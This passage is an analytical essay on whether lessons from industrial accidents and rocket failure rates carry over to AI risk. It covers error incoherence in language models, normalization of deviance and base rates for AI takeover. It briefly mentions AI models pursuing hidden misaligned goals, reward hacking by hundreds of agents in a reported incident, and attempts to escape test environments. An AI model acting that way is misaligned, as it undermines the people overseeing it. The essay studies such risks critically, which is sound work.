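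Their firmest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer, across all the tasks and models. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the answers to each science question by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual for that question. The answers with more reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than usual. This is good evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

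The results for model size are mixed:

- On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent when the questions were easy. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent as smaller models or more so, but this trend was noisy.
- Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, so a greater share of their remaining error was scatter.
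- In a survey, one group of people ranked various AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones tended to rank as less coherent.

Of the three, only the first measures how working language models change with size. The second is a toy problem with a known right answer, and the third records opinions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. In a summary of their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

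This distinction matters for the three barriers. Bias acts as a common cause of failure because every copy of a model makes the same mistake, while variance produces more nearly independent failures. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If an agent's errors come mostly from variance, asking it three times and acting only when the answers agree will catch many of them. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, since it may be unable to undo an action and try again.

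### Criticisms of the paper

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", which suggests a muddled system that cannot carry out a plan. The paper uses it to mean only how much errors vary between runs. A poker program that deliberately varies its play could score as highly incoherent while winning. The researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and revised their wording to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not how many errors a model makes or how consistent it is when it succeeds.

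A second criticism is that the proportion of a model's error that is incoherent doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. One critic imagined a very capable model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its errors would be almost entirely incoherent, yet it might still pursue goals that its users would hate. The researchers replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would tend to differ between copies and over time. Their reply works for goals that arise by chance but not, as they acknowledge, for a bad goal that training rewards.

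Critics also said the paper emphasised the results that supported its claim about model size, when in most of the experiments larger models were equally or less incoherent. The researchers replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three kinds of experiment showed a clear rise in incoherence with size. The abstract now describes the effect of size as dependent on the experiment. The critics have the stronger argument, given what those two kinds of experiment were.

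The dispute over hidden goals is harder to resolve. Measuring bias requires a right answer to compare with the model's answers, so the experiments mostly used tasks that have one. A model that planned to misbehave later would have little reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. The researchers say such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true by definition, but as with a clean test record, the problem is that the bias would appear in the data only if the model acted on its plan during the measurements.

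The paper supports a more modest argument. If AI systems became skilled at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should look consistent, like those of an expert working for the wrong side. Finding scattered failures instead is some evidence against that prediction. It is weak evidence about much more capable systems, partly because the experiments date from summer 2025 and developers have since trained agents to stay on course through far longer tasks. The researchers point out that developers are trying to reduce errors of all kinds, but this does not tell us what the remaining errors will look like.

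The Hugging Face incident looks more like reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by means its developers did not intend, than like the errors of a distracted machine. In Benton's account, hundreds of agents took part, and scattered errors would not ordinarily send so many after the same target. Hägele and colleagues had warned about this kind of failure. They expect that where developers specify goals badly, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models become more capable.

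### How far the paper rescues the old precedents

If Hägele and colleagues are right about most failures, old accidents are better precedents than the agency objection allows. Like a stuck valve, a scattered error does not change in response to the safeguard meant to contain it. Independent interlocks would then work about as well for AI agents as they did for the Therac-20, and a long test record would be about as informative for an AI agent as for an ordinary machine.

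But barriers stop the two kinds of error at different rates. Suppose an AI system makes a million dangerous errors, of which 99% are scattered and 1% are directed at a goal that the barriers obstruct. Three independent barriers together let through one scattered error in a million, so the scattered errors cause about one accident. If one directed error in 100 gets past all three, the 10,000 directed errors cause about 100 accidents. Directed errors then cause nearly all the accidents, even though nearly all the errors are of the familiar, scattered kind.

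Scattered errors would cause half of the accidents only if directed errors were as rare as one in 10,000. The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* cannot show that directed errors are that rare, because in most of their tasks a model had nothing to gain by getting around a safeguard.

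## Whether lessons about organisations transfer better than lessons about machines

People at a company decide how many independent barriers to build around an AI system, whether its errors are scattered or directed at a goal. Those people have deadlines, rivals and managers, as AECL's engineers did. A popular argument for taking old accidents seriously rests on this similarity. A language model has little in common with a rocket booster, but the company that builds it is under pressure, much like the organisations that built the boosters. If accidents come mainly from how organisations behave, the differences between the machines matter much less.

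In the transfer model, the argument is that *t* is high. It is usually based on two theories of accidents, only one of which is really about organisations.

### Three Mile Island and the accidents nobody can prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define both terms in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly changes many others. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex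 but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps came on to replace the water. Pressure then rose in a vessel called the pressurizer while it fell in the reactor core. The operators were watching the pressurizer and feared that it would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that such accidents are incomprehensible while they are happening, and that operators assume something more familiar is going on and act on that assumption. He wrote that good training and backup systems help, but "the complexity of systems outruns all controls."

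The same article contains some of the best evidence against this conclusion. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo asking the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo went from office to office for months. When someone finally asked about it at a water cooler, the answer was roughly that there was no problem. The company sent the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

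Perrow replies that the memo stands out only in hindsight. Plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, or some 3,000 between the two accidents. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, likewise note that victims' lawyers "invariably" find a warning that someone failed to act on. By contrast, *Unsafe at any AUC* says it is a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island are freak results of unforeseeable interactions, and argues that people knew of the hazards and did not act. Perrow is right that a memo found afterwards proves little, but this one described the very mistake that the operators later made, and sending it to a few control rooms would have taken little effort. The accident may have been preventable even if it was hard to foresee in general.

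The theory is also hard to test. In 1981 Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American plants within five years, but scoring that forecast requires deciding what counts as "near". The claim that a normal accident will happen at some plant at some time is even harder to refute, because it has no deadline. If 100 plants each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident per year, the average wait for one would be a century, yet it would still be "inevitable" eventually. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. If nobody can measure complexity and coupling beforehand, a defender can always decide after a long safe record that the system was less tightly coupled than it had seemed.

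*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies normal accident theory to AI and predicts that normal accidents will increase as AI components make systems more complex and harder to understand. That is plausible for an agent that trades shares or runs a chemical plant, but less so for a chatbot that drafts letters, if a person reads them before sending and can catch errors. Normal accident theory is a poor foundation for the argument from organisations because it is about how systems are built, and it applies only to AI systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling.

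### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

Diane Vaughan's theory does concern people. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to treat a warning sign as acceptable because nothing terrible has followed from it. The Challenger accident, which Perrow did not count as a normal accident, shows this process unusually clearly.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and the design assumed that hot gas would never touch either. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documents how that assumption changed:

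| Date | What engineers found | What managers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed | The contractor, Morton Thiokol, kept the design over the objections of some NASA engineers |
| November 1981 | First erosion of an O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Flights continued, and the next top-level flight review did not hear of it |
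| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA stopped listing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches, the calculated maximum, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas got past a main ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
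| April 1985 | One main ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup was eroded too | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, and its project manager waived it for every later flight |

Each decision started from the previous one. The original standard was no damage. After 1981 the engineers asked whether new damage was worse than what they had already accepted, and later whether it was within a calculated limit. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, quotes a manager who compared accepting the first anomaly to losing one's virginity, because "you can't go back."

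Frequent damage even reassured the engineers. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check that the rings were in place. The higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As the pressure went up, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. The engineers had expected more erosion, so when it appeared, it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

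On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, 34 people at three sites spent two hours on the telephone discussing the launch of Challenger, which broke apart the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F. NASA managers attacked their analysis, and four Thiokol managers then withdrew the recommendation during a private break. When NASA asked whether anyone had anything to add, no one spoke. The engineers in Utah did not know that during the break the senior NASA manager on the call had been listing who to telephone to stop the launch. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

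The commission blamed managers who put the schedule first and broke rules about passing information upwards. Vaughan worked through the original records and concluded that the managers had followed every rule. The engineers who objected that night had for years recommended flying despite damage to the rings. In NASA's culture, engineers had to support their arguments with numbers, and the charts these engineers presented were inconsistent, showing damage at 75°F as well as at 53°F.

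The charts would have been more persuasive with the undamaged flights included. In the commission's table of earlier flights, the joints between segments had signs of heat or escaping gas on all 4 flights below 65°F and on 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is about 0.4%. The higher test pressure explains part of the pattern, but among the 15 flights after that change, damage still appeared on all 4 cold flights and on 2 of the 11 warmer ones. It is easier to pick 65°F as the dividing line after the fact, but Vaughan's description of cold as a "weak signal" still fits how the engineers looked at the evidence better than it fits the evidence they had.

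Vaughan also warned in 1997 that NASA had left many of the organisational causes untouched. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of foam struck its wing, and NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted burnt O-rings. A warning published six years before the accident is better evidence than an explanation published after it. The official inquiry agreed with Vaughan about the parallels, but it was not an independent check, since Vaughan joined its staff and wrote the relevant chapter. Columbia is also stronger evidence about whether the problem persisted at NASA than about whether it occurs elsewhere.

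### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues extend Vaughan's theory to AI. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove the danger. At NASA this happened to the engineers who opposed the launch.
- *False assurance from prior success* treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
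- *Structural secrecy* keeps information from the people who need it, through ordinary divisions between departments and levels of management. Nobody has to hide anything. Babcock & Wilcox's wandering memo is a good example.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs when a regulator comes to rely on the company it regulates. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

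Barkett and colleagues find all four conditions at the leading AI developers. The companies are racing each other, and so are their governments. They treat good scores on standard tests, and earlier releases that went well, as evidence of safety. Safety researchers may not be able to influence a release, and several have resigned saying so. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

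Much of this is convincing as a description of the industry, but it is weaker as a prediction. Barkett and colleagues say that the four mechanisms appeared singly in the old cases but appear together in AI. If so, the evidence for each mechanism is roughly one accident, and none of the cases shows what happens when all four combine. Three Mile Island is also used to support two different theories. Perrow blames the plant's complexity, whereas Barkett and colleagues emphasise operators who had grown used to handling small faults informally. Barkett and colleagues reasonably call the two readings complementary, but this means that the accident is not evidence for one over the other.

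They acknowledge most of the limits. They chose well-documented cases, which they write show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure." The full record of normalization exists only after the disaster, so they cannot prove that normalization is happening now. The resignations and revised safety policies at AI companies are consistent with an organisation that is drifting or one that is learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage.

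Another important difference for transfer is that AI developers often have no agreed standard from which to deviate, whereas NASA's engineers could measure erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, because people cannot correct deviations they cannot see. They may be right, but the lack of a standard also makes the claim of falling standards harder to check, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a standard is falling or never existed.

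*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and three co-authors, offers a similar list of six "unlearned lessons" from disasters. They include permanent rush, cultures that punish bad news, and the habit of blaming operators for design failures. The two papers apply history to different concerns, though. Barkett and colleagues worry about systems that might escape control, and cite the Hugging Face incident. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and want attention on harm from systems already in use. Lessons about organisations can support either concern, because they describe how a company misses a danger, whatever that danger is.

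### Organisations with the same signs and no disaster

Neither paper counts the organisations that had these mechanisms but no disaster. As with the chemical plants under schedule pressure, studying only the disasters cannot show whether the mechanisms predict them.

The mechanisms may be very common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry examined (oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail), and they take this as a sign that it occurs in organisations generally. Kroll and colleagues similarly write that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely" in information technology. This helps the case for transfer, since AI companies are unlikely to be exempt, but it weakens the prediction of disaster, because most hospitals and railways go for years without one.

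According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved. If each waiver covered a different component, about three quarters of the critical components had one. The booster joint that destroyed Challenger also had one, but that made a waiver only about 1.3 times as likely for the joint as for critical components in general, so a waiver was nearly useless as a warning. Damage that keeps growing while managers keep raising the acceptable limit is presumably much rarer, and so a better warning. NASA did stop flights to repair other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but nobody seems to have counted how often it did this and how often it raised the limit instead.

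A lesson about organisations can transfer easily and still change the risk estimate very little. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the organisational mechanisms are 90% likely to be real and 80% likely to transfer to AI companies, but are so common that they would raise the risk of some disaster only from 2% to 3%. The transfer model then gives a risk of 2.7%. Now suppose a mechanism in the machine itself is also 90% likely to be real and only 20% likely to transfer, but would raise the risk from 2% to 30%. The model then gives 7%.

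From the 1980s, other researchers studied *high-reliability organisations*, which avoid disaster despite dangerous work. Their examples included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams. They attributed the good safety records to agreement that safety comes first, a shared culture of reliability, constant learning from near misses, and backups for people and equipment. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI must together work as a high-reliability organisation wherever errors could be catastrophic.

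Research on high-reliability organisations deserves as much suspicion as the disaster literature, because researchers chose its cases for their good outcomes. Karlene Roberts, one of the field's founders, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that one can imagine a failure in any second of a dangerous activity. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could have a disaster every day and still qualify. They add that landing on aircraft carriers has a fairly high accident rate.

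Their more important objection is that lessons from air traffic control may not transfer, since it is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft well apart and dividing the sky into sectors. The high-reliability researchers also wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing." AI developers cannot say that about their models. Air traffic control's good record is therefore evidence that Perrow's two properties matter, but rather poor evidence that a careful AI company will be safe. Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism, because he considered mainly backups, which add complexity, while engineers can also simplify a system or remove the hazard.

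The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a book on American nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Purcell (1999), reviewing the book for military doctors, thought the comparison was also relevant to large hospitals. Sagan found a series of near-catastrophes, none of which led to accidental nuclear war, and took them as evidence against the high-reliability view. An optimist could take the same events as evidence that safeguards worked. Choosing between these readings requires finding out what stopped each event. A near miss is some reassurance if a safeguard did what its designers intended, but much less if an officer happened to notice something odd, because the next officer might not.

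Kroll and colleagues give an example closer to AI: site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep very complicated services running. A team agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that "error budget", it delays new launches. Technology companies can evidently accept delays under commercial pressure. But an outage costs the company money immediately, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people, so the same company may not accept delays to make its models safer.

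### What revisions to safety policies could reveal

Barkett and colleagues propose, but have not carried out, a way to tell before a disaster whether an organisation is learning or normalizing deviance. They would examine how AI companies revise their published policies on handling dangerous capabilities. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, such as an incident or a surprising test result, and make its thresholds better defined or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the wording more permissive.

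A researcher would first classify each change as stricter or looser, ideally without knowing its date or the company, and then compare the dates with two separately compiled lists, one of safety findings and one of competitive events. The comparison needs a base rate because rivals release models so often. Suppose 9 of 12 looser changes came within a month after a rival's major release. If 75% of all days fall within such a month, chance alone would produce 9 of 12 on average. If the 9 changes instead came within a week after a release, and those weeks covered 25% of days, a result of 9 or more would happen by chance about once in 2,500 attempts.

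Some events belong on both lists. A rival's release is competition, but it may also show that a capability is safer or more dangerous than people thought. Similarly, a looser rule can be an honest correction of one that was too cautious. OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face incident followed safety information, so it counts as evidence of learning, but only weak evidence. NASA also stopped flying after Challenger, and Vaughan describes in *System Effects* how later budget and political decisions undid some of the improvements.

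Challenger exposes a more serious weakness in the test. NASA tightened its written rules as the danger grew. In December 1982 it put the booster joint in a stricter category, and in July 1985 it imposed a constraint on launches. Someone who read only the rules would have concluded that NASA was learning, but the drift was in the waivers and in how much erosion NASA accepted at each flight review.

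Barkett and colleagues would include the reports that companies publish with each new model. These are probably the most useful part of their plan, because they are closer to NASA's flight reviews than to its rules. A researcher could track one warning sign, such as attempts to escape a test environment, across successive reports and record what each company said it would tolerate and what it then released. If the tolerated level kept rising to match the latest result, that would resemble the history of the O-rings.

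They also suggest studying what former employees say. But the people who resign in protest are not a random sample, and contented colleagues seldom make statements. The Challenger inquiry had the same problem. Vaughan found that some engineers had favoured the launch, but that the commission called only those who had opposed it to testify.

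## Which base rate to start from

The Challenger inquiry also collected estimates of how often a shuttle flight would end in disaster, and the highest was a thousand times the lowest. A base rate can be used to check such estimates, but Challenger's last flight belonged to several reference classes. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, a rate of 0%. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 4%. All four earlier shuttle launches below 65°F had shown signs of heat or gas in the booster joints, though every crew came home. That record looks alarming, but four launches are too few to give a rate.

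Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It arises whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability depends on the classification. They usually treat it as a problem for defining probability as a frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts should shape that belief.

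The reference class problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions of the same kind. A car insurer can group drivers by age, city or type of car, then see which grouping best predicted last year's claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many cases like this, but can't solve it for any single case. Nobody can test groupings this way for the first superhuman AI, because there are no earlier cases to test them on.

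### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the members privately estimated how long the draft would take, and all of them answered between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it.

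The team had taken the *inside view*, which starts from the details of the case at hand, while Fox took the *outside view* in his second answer, starting from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that answer a fluke and says the method gives a roughly correct estimate only if the class of similar cases is properly chosen.

Choosing a reference class involves a trade-off between size and similarity. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. All hardcover novels form a large but very mixed class. The author's own earlier books are a closer match, but there may be only a few, and the new one could sell outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky also accept that some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, are "essentially unique" because almost no relevant record exists. For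 such problems, they write, the expert has to rely on the details of the case.

People who write about AI often call their preferred comparison "the outside view", although it may be a single analogy. Daniel Kokotajlo objects to this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, having found people using the phrase for trend lines, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. The evidence that favours the outside view concerns reference classes with real counts, but the shared label makes these other methods seem well supported too. An analogy can rest on one or two cases and weaker similarities. There is some evidence that the difference matters. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that a whole class of comparable cases gave better results than a few familiar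 ones.

People can also claim the outside view for opposite conclusions. Schneier and Ottenheimer compare AI with aviation, which became safe, and Yudkowsky compares it with space probes, which nobody can repair after launch. Yudkowsky calls such exchanges "reference class tennis". LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarises Yudkowsky's objection that the evidence for the method comes from cases that closely resemble each other, such as Christmas shopping from one year to the next. The inventions of agriculture and the internet are much less alike.

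### Feynman and the record of earlier rockets

The space shuttle is a good test of reference classes because the outcome is now known. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

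The launch range's safety officer, Louis Ullian, had taken the outside view by counting past failures, and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought this rate too high for the shuttle because it included the early flights of new designs. He suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets, or perhaps a little better than 1 in 100 with special care. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure per shuttle flight would be about double these rates.

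NASA officials had rejected this class in a February 1985 document, almost a year before the accident. They argued that the count came from uncrewed rockets and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Engineers may well take more care when lives are at stake, but the officials offered no count to show how much difference this made. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes how decision makers tend to treat a problem as unique and neglect past statistics. The shuttle's own record couldn't support the officials' figure either, since 24 safe flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 12% per flight.

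NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The estimates fared very differently:

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Two boosters, mature design and special care | 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 25% |
| Two boosters, mature design | 1 in 25 | 5.4 | 6% |
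| Two boosters, all rocket flights | 1 in 12 | 11 | 0.06% |

Even the crude count of all rockets was too high by a factor of only about six, while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

Some of the agreement is luck, because only Challenger's loss began with a booster, and a count of booster failures would not cover the foam strike that destroyed Columbia. The overall rate of 1 in 68 also averages over a large change in risk. collectSPACE reports a later NASA analysis that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. If those figures are right, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, and the count of all rockets, including early failures, was the best guide to that period. The shuttle was also a new design, so Feynman may have been too quick to exclude the early flights of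 other rockets. The NASA analysis had the benefit of hindsight, because its model drew on both accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) finds that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the accidents had revealed its causes.

The rocket class worked well because the boosters resembled the rockets in the count, somebody had counted the launches, and a failed launch is hard to overlook or explain away. The exact choice of class also mattered little. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites a worldwide count of 390 failures in 4,378 launches from 1957 to 1999, or 1 in 11. That is about twice Ullian's rate, but either count was enough to show that the managers were wrong by a factor of hundreds at least.

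### Six reference classes for an AI catastrophe

The most thorough attempt to find base rates for an AI catastrophe is a survey by Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). It asks how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction, and what share of humanity's resources it might come to control. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates in six classes, none of which consists of older automation accidents. These are the main figures for a period of fifty years:

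| Class | What the estimates measure | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly superintelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Newly superintelligent species | Share of resources controlled | Under 1 in 10 billion | 50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
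| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills everyone | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources controlled | 4.7% | 50% | 20% | 29% |

Freitas-Groff weighted estimates equally by default, gave less weight to near-duplicates, and sometimes adjusted the weights by intuition. The species class got the most weight, followed by known extinction threats. Depending on how one combines the classes, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of resources under AI control ranges from 5% to 60%.

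Some of these figures depend more on assumptions than on history. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting assumption, under which *n* inventions without an extinction give an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). A list of 7 threatening inventions gives about 6% and a list of 81 gives 0.6%, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from how many inventions someone counts as threatening.

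The arithmetic also needs checking, because the geometric mean for AI systems to date is higher than the highest estimate, which is impossible for a true average. The weights may not add up to one. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

### What an average of such estimates means

In the species class, the highest estimate of resources controlled is more than six billion times the lowest. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about what to compare AI with. Humans now use about half of the world's land, and about half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Other primates are also intelligent but have done nothing comparable. Freitas-Groff therefore also divides the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species, which reduces an extinction share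 of 50% to 6.25% or 0.11%.

The choice of figure depends on whether one thinks superhuman AI would resemble humans (the first figure) or a typical primate (the last). The history of primates doesn't show which is right. In the transfer model, the spread mostly reflects disagreement about *t*, the chance that the mechanism carries over to AI.

Averaging hides this disagreement, and the result depends heavily on the type of average. For the highest and lowest estimates in this class, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.0006%. Very low estimates greatly affect the geometric mean but barely change the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the highest estimates. If the lowest estimate were a hundred times lower still, the arithmetic mean would stay at 25% but the geometric mean would fall to a tenth of its value.

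The arithmetic mean gives the overall probability if exactly one of the estimates is correct and each is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean is often better if the estimates are all noisy measurements of one quantity, with errors that multiply it up or down. The species estimates fit neither description well. The share of land that humans use and the share of living matter that an average primate species controls are different quantities, so their average has no obvious meaning.

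Freitas-Groff reasonably answers the charge of reference class tennis by saying that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a survey shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In this survey, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. This result is useful and does not depend on any of the averages.

### Whether to use such probabilities at all

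Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record of personal judgment, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases can't supply a base rate for AI risk because no suitable reference class exists, though they accept that suitability is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of class, which an insurer can tolerate. But they write that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths give us no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Physicists can use theory to estimate asteroid risk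 because they can model how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no such model exists for AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median estimate among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

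A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. By their calculation, detecting the difference would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and a trillion with another.

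They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such estimates, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Part of their argument is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who call for restrictions carry the burden of proof.

One reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the probability of a disaster still makes a judgment about it when deciding whether to act. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. A government that rejects the rule after comparing only costs and benefits is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 1 in 10,000. It may have other good reasons to reject the rule, including the one about freedom, but then its decision does not depend on the lack of a reference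 class.

In another reply, a reader commenting on the essay asks whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. The commenter doubts that anyone can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. The commenter would also want policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that legislators should not give weight to a figure such as 3% just because it is a number. They also give specific reasons to suspect that estimates are too high, for example that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. But a bias of unknown size is a reason to lower an estimate somewhat, not to treat the risk as negligible. The replies are stronger on this point, because a risk without a reference class is unknown rather than low.

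### Four tests for a reference class

Not every conclusion about AI is in this position. The shuttle case and the failures of the species class suggest four tests:

- *Shared mechanism.* The outcome should come about in the same way in the class as in the new case.
- *Countable exposure.* Somebody must be able to count the cases that went well.
- *Stability.* The rate should be steady, or change in a way that people understand.
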